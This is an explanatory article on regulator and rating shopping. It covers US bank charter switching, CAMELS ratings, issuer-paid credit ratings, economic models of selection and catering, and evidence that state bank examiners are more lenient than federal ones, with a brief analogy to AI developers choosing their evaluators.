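# Regulator shopping: what happens when the overseen choose their overseers, from banks and credit ratings to AI developers

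## What does it mean to choose one's own overseer?

A US bank that dislikes its examiners can apply for a different charter, its legal licence to operate, and a new charter can bring new examiners. Colonial Bank of Montgomery, Alabama, switched charters in June 2008, while its federal supervisor was preparing to downgrade it and drafting an order against it. The order never took effect, and regulators shut the bank in August 2009 in one of the biggest failures of the financial crisis (Mullin, *Shopping for Bank Regulators*, 2019).

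Regulator shopping means choosing or changing one's regulator to get more favourable treatment. It is one of several arrangements in which a firm has some say over who judges it. An overseer here means any body whose verdict on a firm or product matters to other people, such as a regulator, a rating agency, an auditor or an evaluator of AI systems. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and an AI developer may choose and pay the outside body that tests its model. The worry is that an overseer whose clients can leave has a reason to be lenient. But there is also a respectable case for letting firms choose, since an agency that can never lose a bank has little reason to keep its fees down or respond to small banks.

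### Who supervises a US bank, and who pays

Commercial banks in the United States hold either a national or a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency founded in 1863, grants national charters and examines the banks that hold them. State banking departments charter the other commercial banks, which also have a federal supervisor. The Federal Reserve supervises those that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government's deposit insurer, supervises those that have not. State and federal examiners generally take turns examining these banks. Thrifts, the savings institutions that lend mainly on homes, had their own federal agency from 1989, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it closed the following year.

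| Institution | Charter from | Federal supervisor | Who collects supervisory fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC | OCC |
| State bank, Federal Reserve member | State department | Federal Reserve | State department, in most states |
| State bank, not a member | State department | FDIC | State department, in most states |
| Federal thrift, until 2011 | OTS | OTS | OTS |

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) reports that fees from national banks cover almost all of the OCC's budget and that most state departments also charge their banks, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge commercial banks nothing for supervision. The OTS also drew most of its revenue from the institutions it supervised. The FDIC does collect insurance premiums, but from every insured bank, whatever its charter, so it doesn't lose a customer when a bank switches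 charters. It also bears the losses when an insured bank fails, even if another agency supervised that bank.

Because fees rise with a bank's assets, a regulator can lose significant revenue when a single large bank leaves. Rosen (2005) reports in *Switching primary federal regulators* that the OCC lost fees equal to 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after its merger with Chemical Bank in 1995. New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue when Chase's successor, J. P. Morgan Chase, returned to a national charter after merging with Bank One in 2004, according to the same paper.

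The agencies openly compete on price. Texas advertises "lower costs" to banks considering its charter, and Tennessee promotes its lower fees and greater accessibility. The OCC lowered its fees in 2019 and again in September 2025, when it cut the rates in its general schedule by 30 percent on assets up to $40 billion and by 22 percent above that (OCC 2025). It has kept the lower rates for 2026. A bank that switches regulators to save on fees may still get the same scrutiny as before.

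A healthy bank can change regulators without much difficulty. It needs no permission from the agency it is leaving, though the agency it wants to join must accept it and should turn away banks that look unsafe. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of primary federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, about 85 a year. Roughly one bank in ten moved at least once, and a third of the moves followed a merger, when two banks with different regulators have to settle on one. In the decade after the financial crisis, Mullin counted an average of 25 banks a year leaving national charters for state ones and two a year going the other way.

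### The number that banks care about

Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The name stands for the six components they grade: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They combine the component scores into a composite, using judgment about which components matter most for that bank. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which includes the federal agencies and a committee of state regulators, devised the system in 1979 so that different agencies would use the same scale. More than 8,500 institutions now fall under it, and the agencies treat the scores as highly confidential, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The agencies share a bank's score with its directors and senior managers but not with its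 depositors or shareholders.

The drop from 2 to 3 matters most. A bank rated 1 or 2 is considered fundamentally sound, and its supervisors mostly leave it alone. A 3 brings more frequent examinations and usually what supervisors call informal action, a set of agreed corrections that stops short of a legal order. Formal orders tend to come at 4 or 5. Fees can also rise, since the OCC adds a surcharge for banks rated 3, 4 or 5 on the ground that they take more of its examiners' time. A bank rated 3 also loses its legal status as "well managed". That status can allow a bank to expand in certain ways without asking its regulators first, as the FFIEC explained in a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

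The same notice cites research by Kupiec and colleagues, who found substantially lower loan growth at banks after a downgrade. Examiners downgrade banks that are already weakening, so some of the difference probably comes from the underlying trouble and not the score, although the researchers tried to allow for this. Even if the score itself has a smaller effect, these consequences explain why the managers of a bank on the border between 2 and 3 would care a lot about who assigns the score.

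Much of the composite rating depends on judgment, especially the management score. The agencies reviewed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that, of the six component scores, management had the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years. Banks had complained that examiners marked them down for faulty paperwork, so in May 2026 the FFIEC proposed that weak risk management should generally lead to a management score of 3 or worse only if it creates material financial risk. The proposal made exceptions for failings such as unreliable reporting or serious breaches of law. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision, the first comprehensive one in 30 years, which keeps the basic structure and narrows the grading to risks that could materially affect a bank's condition.

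The council can only recommend the new version, however, and each agency has to adopt it separately. The OCC's examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). If the agencies adopt it at different times, a rating of 3 from one may temporarily mean something slightly different from a 3 from another.

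### Credit ratings and who buys them

A credit rating is also a grade, but a private firm issues it and anyone may see it. It is the firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time, usually expressed in letters from AAA at the top to D for a borrower in default. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominate the business. Their grades do more than inform investors, because rules restrict many pension funds, insurers and banks to bonds above a certain grade or make lower-rated bonds more costly for them to hold.

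For about the first sixty years of credit ratings, investors paid for them. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings to investors in printed manuals, and the agencies that followed him also relied on subscriptions. In the early 1970s, agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and public bodies that sell the bonds. Historians offer several reasons for the change. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to read ratings without subscribing. The collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had also frightened buyers of corporate debt, so sound borrowers were willing to pay to prove their soundness. The issuer-pays model, as it is known, has been the norm ever since, so the party that wants a high rating is also the agency's customer.

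Incentives also depend on whether the rating is public. A bank wants a good CAMELS score, which is confidential, because of how its regulator will act on it, whereas an issuer buys a credit rating to show to other people. Investors who know that the issuer paid can in principle discount the rating, but before 2008 many evidently did not. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk."

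### Situations that look alike

A bank that changes regulator replaces one public authority with another. It must always have a regulator, it cannot collect opinions from several and keep the most favorable, and the agency it approaches can refuse it. Legal authority over the bank goes with its charter, so the old regulator loses that authority as well as the bank's fees.

A bond issuer has more freedom than a bank. It can show a planned bond to several agencies, hear roughly what grade each would give, and then pay for and publish only the favourable opinions. This practice is known as rating shopping. If the agencies' opinions differ, the published ones will be too favourable on average, even if every agency is honest, because the issuer left out the others. In catering, an agency bends its own standard to win or keep the client. Both practices can produce the same inflated grade, but a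 rule that made issuers disclose every opinion they received would deal only with shopping. AI developers that select and pay their evaluators are more like bond issuers than banks, because they can hire several evaluators, or none unless a law or a customer requires one.

Some firms face several overseers but choose none of them. The standard example is a state bank that state and federal examiners take turns examining on a set schedule. One examiner may still be stricter than the other under identical rules, and the difference between their verdicts is called a leniency gap. Such a gap is not evidence of shopping, because the bank did not choose its examiner, but it does show that a bank able to choose could find a more lenient one.

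Regulator shopping is defined partly by motive, so a raw count of charter changes is a poor measure of it. Fifth Third Bank took a national charter in 2019 because, its spokesman said, it operated in many states and preferred a single examiner to one in each state. Small banks have mostly gone the other way, and one reason they give is that a state regulator is nearer and easier to reach. Chase Manhattan changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that the bank could sell insurance. The moves by J. P. Morgan Chase and HSBC are harder to classify. Both left New York charters for national ones after the OCC ruled in 2004 that national banks were exempt from a wider range of state laws, including laws against predatory lending. They wanted different rules, which they could get without a gentler examiner. They were still choosing a regulator for better treatment, but a study that looks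 only at examination scores would miss the benefit.

Regulator shopping also differs from bribery, which is the crime of secretly paying an official to breach a duty. A bank pays its supervisory fee to the agency under a published schedule, and it breaks no law by taking that fee elsewhere. If the agency becomes more lenient as a result, it may do so through small decisions about what to write up and how soon, without any examiner acting in bad faith. This leniency is therefore harder to detect and prosecute than bribery.

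Lobbying aims to change the rules themselves, while regulator shopping changes only who applies them to a particular bank. A bank that persuades Congress or an agency to relax a capital requirement also changes the law for its competitors, and it usually has to argue for the change where opponents can reply. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission treated the financial industry's lobbying and campaign contributions as a cause of weak oversight separate from regulator shopping. But shopping can also lead to looser rules, because an agency that fears losing banks may relax its rules for all of them, even if none has asked it to.

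### From "competition in laxity" to the financial crisis

Banks began comparing regulators almost as soon as there were two kinds. Many declined the new national charters of 1863 because the standards seemed stricter than those of the states, and most switched only after Congress put a 10 percent tax on state bank notes in 1865. In 1932 the Federal Reserve Board complained to the Senate that competition between banks inside and outside the Federal Reserve System had seriously hampered supervision.

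In October 1974, after a year with the two largest bank failures the country had yet seen, Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns told the American Bankers Association in Honolulu that the regulatory structure "fosters what has sometimes been called 'competition in laxity'" (*Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*, 1974). The phrase, which stuck, was already in use, although Rosen credits Burns with it and gives it as "competition for laxity". Burns meant a subtle rivalry among agencies "sometimes to relax constraints, sometimes to delay corrective measures", and it is the delay that fits Colonial Bank.

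Burns allowed that the rivalry might have helped for a time to loosen the overcautious restrictions left over from the Great Depression. But he saw no reason why banks should "continue to be free to choose their regulators", and he expected that a substantial reorganization would be necessary. He named no bank or agency, and said only that bankers knew perfectly well how regulators were played off against one another. He also headed one of the competing agencies. His speech is therefore rather weak evidence of how large the problem was, though it is good evidence that a well-placed official believed in it.

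No such reorganization had happened by the crisis of 2007 and 2008, which revived the charge. President Obama complained in 2009 that financial institutions had been able to "shop for the regulator of their choice", and critics pointed above all to the OTS, which had supervised several of the largest failed lenders. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011 that the government had let firms "pick their preferred regulators in what became a race to the weakest supervisor." Only the commission's Democratic members supported these findings, according to a press account that Rusch quotes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. The commission also blamed regulators for failing to use powers they plainly had. Its examples included the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's handling of Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission's handling of the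 big investment banks. Supervision could evidently be weak for reasons that had little to do with banks threatening to switch regulators.

By then Congress had abolished the OTS and made it harder for a troubled bank to change its charter. It acted largely on anecdotes about banks that had switched regulators and then failed or received a better score. In 2014 Rezende wrote that the case against switching still rested on anecdotes, and that no one had yet shown that changing regulators changes a bank's score.

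## How can choice among overseers lower standards, and when can it raise them?

Economists had explained how choice could make verdicts more lenient well before anyone measured whether it did. Clients can select the overseer who gives the most favorable verdict, and overseers can relax their standards to attract clients. Competition affects these two problems differently. Adding overseers almost automatically makes the selection problem worse, because clients have more verdicts to choose from, but the effect on overseers' honesty is harder to predict.

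### Selecting the best of several honest verdicts

Suppose a product, such as a bond or an AI model, has a true quality of 0 and needs a score of 1 to pass, so it should fail. Each evaluator reports the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single evaluator will then pass the product by mistake 16 percent of the time. If the seller consults three evaluators and publishes only the highest score, the product fails only when all three score it below 1. The chance of that is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60 percent, so the product passes about 40 percent of the time. With five evaluators it passes 58 percent of the time, even though all five are honest and none has relaxed its standard.

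The seller's benefit also depends on how much honest evaluators disagree. The table shows the chance that the same product passes when their errors are smaller or larger.

| Standard deviation of the errors | One evaluator | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 58% |
| 2 | 31% | 67% | 84% |

The top row might describe an ordinary corporate bond, which every agency analyses in much the same way, and the bottom row a complicated new security with little history behind it. Consulting three evaluators instead of one adds about 4 percentage points to the pass rate in the first case and 36 in the second, so sellers have more to gain from shopping when a product is complex. Shopping also works only if the evaluators' errors are at least partly independent, since a seller gains nothing from a second evaluator who always agrees with the first.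 If half the variance of each error came from a source common to all three evaluators, such as the same faulty data, the 40 percent in the middle row would fall to 32 percent.

Shopping helps good products too. A product with a true quality of 2 deserves to pass, but a single evaluator will fail it 16 percent of the time, while the best of three scores will almost always be high enough. A seller who wants a second opinion may therefore be right to complain about the first. But shopping also makes a pass less informative. If half of all products have a quality of 2 and half a quality of 0, then 84 percent of the products that pass a single evaluator are good. When sellers publish only the best of three scores, the figure drops to 71 percent. If they had to publish all three and readers took the average, it would rise to 96 percent. Extra evaluators improve the information if everyone sees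 their scores, but can make it worse if the seller may withhold some of them.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a bond issuer that can ask one or two unbiased agencies for a private "shadow" rating, then decides what to publish and auctions the bonds. Publishing a second rating makes investors more certain of what they are buying, and they will pay more for that certainty. But a second rating much lower than the first also makes the bond look worse. The issuer therefore publishes both ratings when they are close together and only the higher one otherwise.

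Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without much apparent harm until the 2000s. One possible explanation is that the mix of rated products shifted toward complex ones. Sales of one complex security, the structured-finance collateralized debt obligation, which repackages other debts, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. The explanation is plausible, though other things also changed in those years. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) later found signs of ratings shopping among corporate bonds, strongest for the complex ones.

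If issuers publish only their best rating, adding agencies cannot reduce the bias and may increase it. Issuers who can withhold ratings may also prefer more complicated bonds, because the agencies will disagree about them. Issuers who must publish every rating prefer simple bonds, because investors pay more for what they understand.

The bias has a limit, because once the errors are very large, investors pay little attention to ratings and issuers stop buying them. In a numerical example from Skreta and Veldkamp, this happens when the errors are nearly three times as large as the variation in the bond's payoff. The table above leaves this effect out because it assumes that readers trust a pass however noisy the scores are.

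### When the overseer bends

Catering can occur even when experts agree. Suppose an overseer knows that a client's product should fail. The client is worth 30 in future fees, and a strict verdict would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, so strictness costs the overseer 9 on average. Leniency also carries an expected loss, which is the chance that someone discovers it times the damage that exposure would do. Strictness is more profitable only if that loss exceeds 9. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the damage has to be more than 180, the value of six such clients. The client doesn't need to threaten anything, because the overseer can do this calculation itself.

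Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, made a version of this argument about company auditors in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain how it works in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit is expensive. Firms competing for the client bid below that cost and expect to recover the money from later fees. The client can take those fees away by leaving. But an auditor with many clients risks all their fees if it is caught favouring one of them. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall as the argument assumes.

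Dependence on fees does not always make overseers lenient. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether the offices of audit firms were easier on their larger clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, it found that larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, a formal warning that the company may not survive. One possible reason is that a large client's failure would do an auditor more damage. A public agency funded by fees faces a similar calculation, although its officials must also consider their careers and the politicians they answer to.

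*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models catering and shopping together. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. A rating agency receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. Since no issuer will pay for a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. If it offers a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

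The agency therefore inflates the rating when its fee is larger than the future profits it expects to lose. That expected loss is the probability that the investment really is bad, times the probability that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the agency's future profits. The authors admit that it is optimistic to assume investors can recognise a lie after a default. In practice an agency can usually say it made an honest mistake, which lowers the chance of exposure and makes inflating ratings more attractive than in the model.

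The model depends on naive buyers. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and are not fooled, but others, whom the authors call trusting, take every rating at face value. These trusting investors might be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments turn out. The more of them there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating. The model therefore predicts the most inflation in a boom, when trusting investors are plentiful and defaults, which would expose the agency, are rare.

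The best-known result is that one agency can serve the market better than two. Suppose agencies are honest and each is independently right 80 percent of the time. A single agency will call a bad investment good 20 percent of the time. With two agencies, the chance that at least one does so is 36 percent, and the issuer will publish that rating and leave out the other. In the model, the issuer can then set a price that only trusting investors will pay. Sophisticated investors turn down an investment they would have bought at a fair price, and the information in the second rating goes unused.

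Shopping causes the harm here, since both agencies are honest. Competition has a mixed effect on the temptation to lie. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for one and so gains less by lying, but each probably also has less future business to lose. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings, which is an important exception to the result. Two agencies would also beat one if issuers had to buy both ratings, good or bad, because neither agency would gain by lying and investors would see both opinions. The argument against competition is therefore an argument against letting issuers withhold ratings while agencies compete.

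In other models, the problem lies with the agencies themselves. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also model the trade-off between reputation and fees, and find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings under competition than under monopoly. Fulghieri (2013), by contrast, considers agencies that may rate an issuer without being asked. An unfavourable unsolicited rating shows investors that the agency can resist the temptation to inflate, which improves its reputation, and under certain conditions the practice leads to stricter standards. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how an agency earns a reputation and what it can do with one, and theory alone cannot settle which assumptions are right.

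### Can readers correct for it?

A reader who knows what the seller has done can undo much of the bias. In the example above, someone who knows the published score is the best of three can raise the pass mark from 1 to about 1.6. The poor product will then pass 16 percent of the time, as it did with a single evaluator.

If investors know how many ratings an issuer obtained, that may be enough to make it publish all of them. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models a market with honest agencies and fully rational investors. When investors know that an issuer has obtained two ratings but published only one, they assume the other is bad. Issuers whose second rating is better than investors assume will publish it, which lowers investors' estimate of the ratings that remain hidden. In the end every issuer publishes every rating, and the bias disappears.

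The argument fails when outsiders do not know which agencies the issuer approached. A single published rating may mean that the issuer bought only one, or that it bought two and hid the worse. Rational investors discount the rating to allow for both possibilities, so they do not overpay on average. They still pay too much for some projects and too little for others, and some bad projects get funding. Because issuers cannot prove that they have not shopped, they also feel compelled to buy more ratings than they need. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* provides some evidence of this discounting. It found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds with upward-biased ratings.

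Even the number of verdicts can be hard to define. An issuer may get an informal opinion that neither side calls a rating. It may also respond to a disappointing opinion by restructuring the bond, and Skreta and Veldkamp note that after a tiny change the earlier opinion no longer applies to the bond on sale. Their model assumes that investors do not correct for selection at all. They argue that investors had learned to trust ratings over decades of simple bonds and could not quickly tell that things had changed. That is reasonable for a new market but less so for one in which buyers have already been misled. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that shopping might stop being profitable once investors expect it.

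Catering is harder to correct for than selection, because the reader would need to know how far each overseer had moved its standard.

Some readers don't want to correct the bias. A pension fund that can only buy bonds with a minimum grade benefits from an inflated rating even if it knows the truth, because the rating lets it buy a bond it otherwise couldn't. It can still use its own judgment to decide what to pay. Other readers have no reason to look. Schooner remarks in *Recent Challenges to the Persistent Dual Banking System* that bank customers neither know nor care which charter their bank holds. Their indifference is sensible, since the government insures most of their deposits.

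### The case for letting firms choose

Defenders of choice doubt the assumption behind all of this, that the overseer's standard is right and any softening is a loss. Two decades after Burns's speech, Greenspan (1994), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that "every bank should have a choice of federal regulator." He reasoned that a regulator is severely criticized when banks fail but gets no credit when sensible lending helps the economy grow, so if left alone it will tend to be too strict. He also thought banks needed a "safety valve" against arbitrary decisions, because banking laws are general and leave the details to the agencies. He added that changing regulators was neither easy nor common, but thought the possibility was enough to restrain the agencies.

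Greenspan, like Burns, had a stake in the outcome, since he was opposing plans for a single regulator that would have taken away most of the Federal Reserve's supervisory work. But his point about incentives does not depend on who makes it, and Rosen makes a similar one, suggesting that some examiners want a "quiet life" and would rather supervise banks whose business is simple to assess. They may discourage a useful new product because approving it could only bring them work or blame.

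In the retention example, the expected loss of 9 in fees would also deter an overseer from insisting on something useless, which is welcome. The threat of losing a client discourages necessary and unnecessary strictness equally, so whether it does good depends on which kind the overseer is more inclined to.

Choice can also match firms with overseers that suit them better. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described towns that offer different mixes of taxes and public services, and households that move to the town they prefer. Rosen notes that a version of this reasoning supports having several bank regulators, because each can specialise. A small-town lender may do better with a state examiner who knows the local economy, while a bank with complicated trading operations may need the more sophisticated staff that Schooner expects at a federal agency.

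Scott (1977) gives the fullest version of the argument as applied to banks in *The Dual Banking System*, comparing the agencies to firms selling different brands of regulation. He expected competition to widen the range of business open to banks but leave the main safety rules largely unchanged. An agency that raised its capital requirement alone would risk losing banks, and one that lowered it alone would risk blame for any failures. He also thought that agencies fought harder to keep the banks they had than to attract new ones. If he was right, competition removes restrictions on what banks may sell without driving down safety standards, but it also makes it hard for any agency to tighten a safety rule that is too loose.

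Butler and Macey (1988), in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, replied that hardly any such competition existed. A bank could choose only between a national charter and one from its home state, the new regulator could turn it away, and Congress could override any state that became too generous. They conceded that in a few cases the states had pushed federal regulators to loosen their rules. One case was the NOW account, in effect a checking account that paid interest, which a state-chartered bank introduced when federal rules forbade interest on ordinary checking deposits. Competition there helped to remove a rule that did depositors no obvious good.

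### What decides which effect prevails

Butler and Macey list four conditions under which, according to economists, competition between governments should produce good rules. Firms must be able to move at low cost, and each government must be free to set its own rules. The consequences of those rules must fall within the government's own territory. Its lawmakers must respond when it loses population, market share or revenue because of bad rules.

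The requirement that a government live with the consequences of its own rules matters most for banks. When Butler and Macey wrote, every bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance, however risky it was. A state that let its banks take more risks could benefit from the extra lending, and if the banks failed, a fund that banks nationwide paid into would cover the depositors. Butler and Macey therefore thought that real competition among bank regulators, had there been any, would have become the competition in laxity that Burns feared. They illustrated the temptation with Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, who intervened in 1987 to keep federal authorities from closing insolvent savings and loan associations in his home state of Texas.

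Butler and Macey contrasted banking with company law, in which American states compete to attract incorporations and Delaware has done best. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares, so managers have some reason to choose a state with good law. Critics, among them the legal scholar William Cary, have called this a race to the bottom too, but the people who bear the loss can at least demand a lower share price. To create the same pressure in banking, Butler and Macey proposed insurance premiums that rose with risk and freedom to open branches across state lines. Congress ordered risk-based premiums in 1991 and opened up interstate branching in 1994, so their objection is weaker now than in 1988. It would disappear only if premiums tracked risk closely.

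Credit ratings meet some of the four conditions and badly fail another. An issuer can easily switch agencies, and an agency notices at once when it loses business. But investors, who did not choose the agency, bear the loss from an inaccurate rating. Easy switching is then a drawback, because it gives more power to the issuer, which doesn't bear that loss. Whether investors can protect themselves depends on how much they can see of the issuer's dealings with the agencies, and on whether they are buying the bond for its merits or for its rating.

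The effect of competition also depends on which mistakes are likely to be exposed, and this varies among overseers. A bank failure is public and leads people to ask who was supervising, whereas nobody sees the loans that an overcautious examiner prevented. As Greenspan argued, this asymmetry makes bank regulators lean towards strictness, which competition can help correct. The asymmetry is weaker during a long boom, when few banks fail and leniency goes unnoticed for years. A rating agency paid by issuers has less reason to be too strict, so competition for their business is more likely to make it too lenient.

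Competition could still raise standards if accurate overseers won business from inaccurate ones. That requires someone with the power to choose who values accuracy and can recognise it. Jeon and Lovo show how competition can fail to reward accuracy even when credit rating agencies' fees do not depend on the ratings they give. As long as issuers and investors trust an established agency, a more accurate newcomer may never get the business it needs to prove itself.

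## Do state and federal bank examiners apply the same rules equally strictly?

Switching regulators can get a bank a more lenient examiner only if some examiners are more lenient than others. State and federal examiners score banks on the same CAMELS scale, but average scores alone don't show who is stricter, because banks choose their charters. If state-chartered banks score better than national ones, their examiners may be more lenient, or the banks may be sounder. If weak banks seek out a lenient agency, their low scores could make it look strict.

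Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, show that comparing scores across different banks can mislead. Across all US commercial banks and thrifts from 1996 to 2010, the OCC appeared to score banks 0.13 points worse than state examiners did, and the OTS 0.16 points worse, after adjusting for capital, profits, bad loans and size. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself under different regulators, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Those estimates were very imprecise because few banks switched to or from these agencies, and the banks that switched had chosen to. For their main results, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014, the researchers used banks whose examiners changed without the bank having any say.

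### Examiners who take turns

Since 1991 federal law has required an on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. State-chartered banks also had to undergo state examinations. To reduce this duplication, Congress allowed state examinations to replace federal ones in the Riegle Act of 1994, and state and federal examiners began to alternate on a schedule set by the calendar, regardless of the bank's condition.

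Suppose state examiners give a bank a 1, the FDIC gives it a 2 the next year, and then the two repeat those scores. The bank's condition may have changed, but it is unlikely to have worsened before each federal visit and recovered before each state one. A bank in steady decline could produce a misleading gap, since whichever examiner came later would give the worse score. Over thousands of banks this evens out, because roughly half began the period with a federal examiner and half with a state one. If one bank in ten followed the 1-2-1-2 pattern and the other nine got the same score from both examiners, the average leniency gap would be 0.1 points.

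The researchers estimated this average with a regression that gives every bank its own baseline and every quarter its own adjustment. The baselines remove lasting differences between banks, and the adjustments remove the effects of events that hit all banks at once, such as a recession. This leaves the difference between a bank's scores in federal turns and in state turns.

The sample has 45,102 observations, one for each turn, from 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation, so the study mostly concerns healthy banks. The banks were also small. Member banks had to have assets below $10 billion, and average assets in 1996 were $160 million for members and $95 million for nonmembers. The FDIC examined a bank alone only if its assets were below $250 million, and it examined larger banks jointly with the state. The researchers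 credited each joint examination to the agency that led it and report that leaving out the larger banks did not change the results.

### How large the gap is

The same bank scored 0.095 points worse on average when a federal agency led the examination, with a standard error of 0.011. Scores run from 1 to 5 but seldom change, and the gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's score over time. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC were equally strict by this measure. Allowing for each bank's size, capital and profits reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.081.

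Federal examiners gave worse scores on all six components:

| Component | How much worse federal examiners scored it (points) |
|---|---|
| Management | 0.119 |
| Asset quality | 0.083 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 0.083 |
| Earnings | 0.078 |
| Capital adequacy | 0.074 |
| Liquidity | 0.057 |

The gap between state and federal examiners is widest in the management score, where they have the most discretion. It is also clear in the scores for capital and earnings, where they have plenty of figures to use, so the vagueness of the management score cannot explain the whole gap.

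In Agarwal and colleagues' summary, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, but the counts vary with the kind of rating change.

| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Federal examiners made 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners, and 2.2 times as many downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which banks most want to avoid. The gap was wider for the Federal Reserve, which made 73 percent of all downgrades at the banks it shared with the states, than for the FDIC, which made 60 percent.

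State examiners also made more of the upgrades, and the researchers conclude that they were partly undoing federal decisions. The average score rises by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination and falls by 0.05 after the state examination that follows. The upgrades are weaker evidence of leniency than the downgrades. Because the examiners alternate, a state examiner is usually the next to visit a bank that a federal examiner has just downgraded, and some of those banks will have fixed the problem by then. State examiners would therefore make more upgrades even if they were no softer. The upgrade figures also changed more between versions of the study. The FDIC's share of upgrades at its banks fell from 58 percent in the first version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) to 46 percent in the revised one, while its share of downgrades fell from 65 to 60 percent.

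### What banks do under a federal examiner

Banks also reported worse results during federal turns. Nonperforming loans, those at least 90 days late or no longer accruing interest, rose by 0.038 percentage points from an average of 1.16 percent of all loans. Return on assets fell by 0.017 points from an average of 0.96 percent, and expenses rose. Banks probably admitted to bad loans sooner and set money aside to cover them, since the change of examiner presumably did not affect whether borrowers paid. Provisions for losses were also higher, which supports this explanation. Most of the change was in real estate loans.

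Capital ratios also rose slightly, though that result is only weakly significant. Loan growth did not measurably change, so there was no sign that federal strictness reduced lending to these banks' customers, at least over the year or so that a turn lasts. All these effects are small, but they are causal in the same sense as the gap in scores because they are estimated from the same rotation.

Some banks seem to have prepared for the stricter federal examiners. Expenses, profits and nonperforming loans began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination. If these preparations raised banks' federal scores, the true difference in strictness is larger than 0.095.

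### Whether leniency does harm

The gap could mean that state examiners are too soft or that federal ones are too harsh. To find out which, the researchers checked whether the gap was wider in states where banks fared worse. It was about 40 percent wider in states with a bank-failure rate one standard deviation above average, and about 65 percent wider where the share of problem banks, those rated 4 or 5, was that far above average. It also tended to be wider where banks had repaid less of the money they received under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the federal bailout of 2008, and where the assets of failed or troubled banks sold at deeper discounts.

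These are correlations across states, and the researchers say a causal reading would require further assumptions. When all four measures go into one regression, the link with failures falls almost to zero and the link with bailout repayments is no longer statistically significant. The problem-bank and discount results persist, but examiners decide which banks are problem banks. Local slumps could also explain much of the pattern, since they make banks fail and, as the researchers found separately, make state examiners more lenient.

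Evidence from individual banks is somewhat stronger. Banks that federal examiners had scored more harshly than state examiners were more likely to end up rated 4 or 5. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap went with about a 40 percent higher likelihood, after allowing for the bank's past scores and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction. But federal examiners may have been quicker to spot banks that were going to get into trouble anyway. That would make their scores more accurate without showing that state leniency caused the trouble.

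The gap might also reflect a sensible division of labour, in which a quick state check every other year catches the obvious problems and a thorough federal examination catches the rest, at lower cost than two thorough ones. Agarwal and colleagues reply that a less thorough examiner would have no reason to reverse the thorough one's decisions, though the upgrades are ambiguous for the reason given above. They also point out that the gap widens when the local economy is weak. An efficient division of labour would be unlikely to make the state check lighter when banks most need watching.

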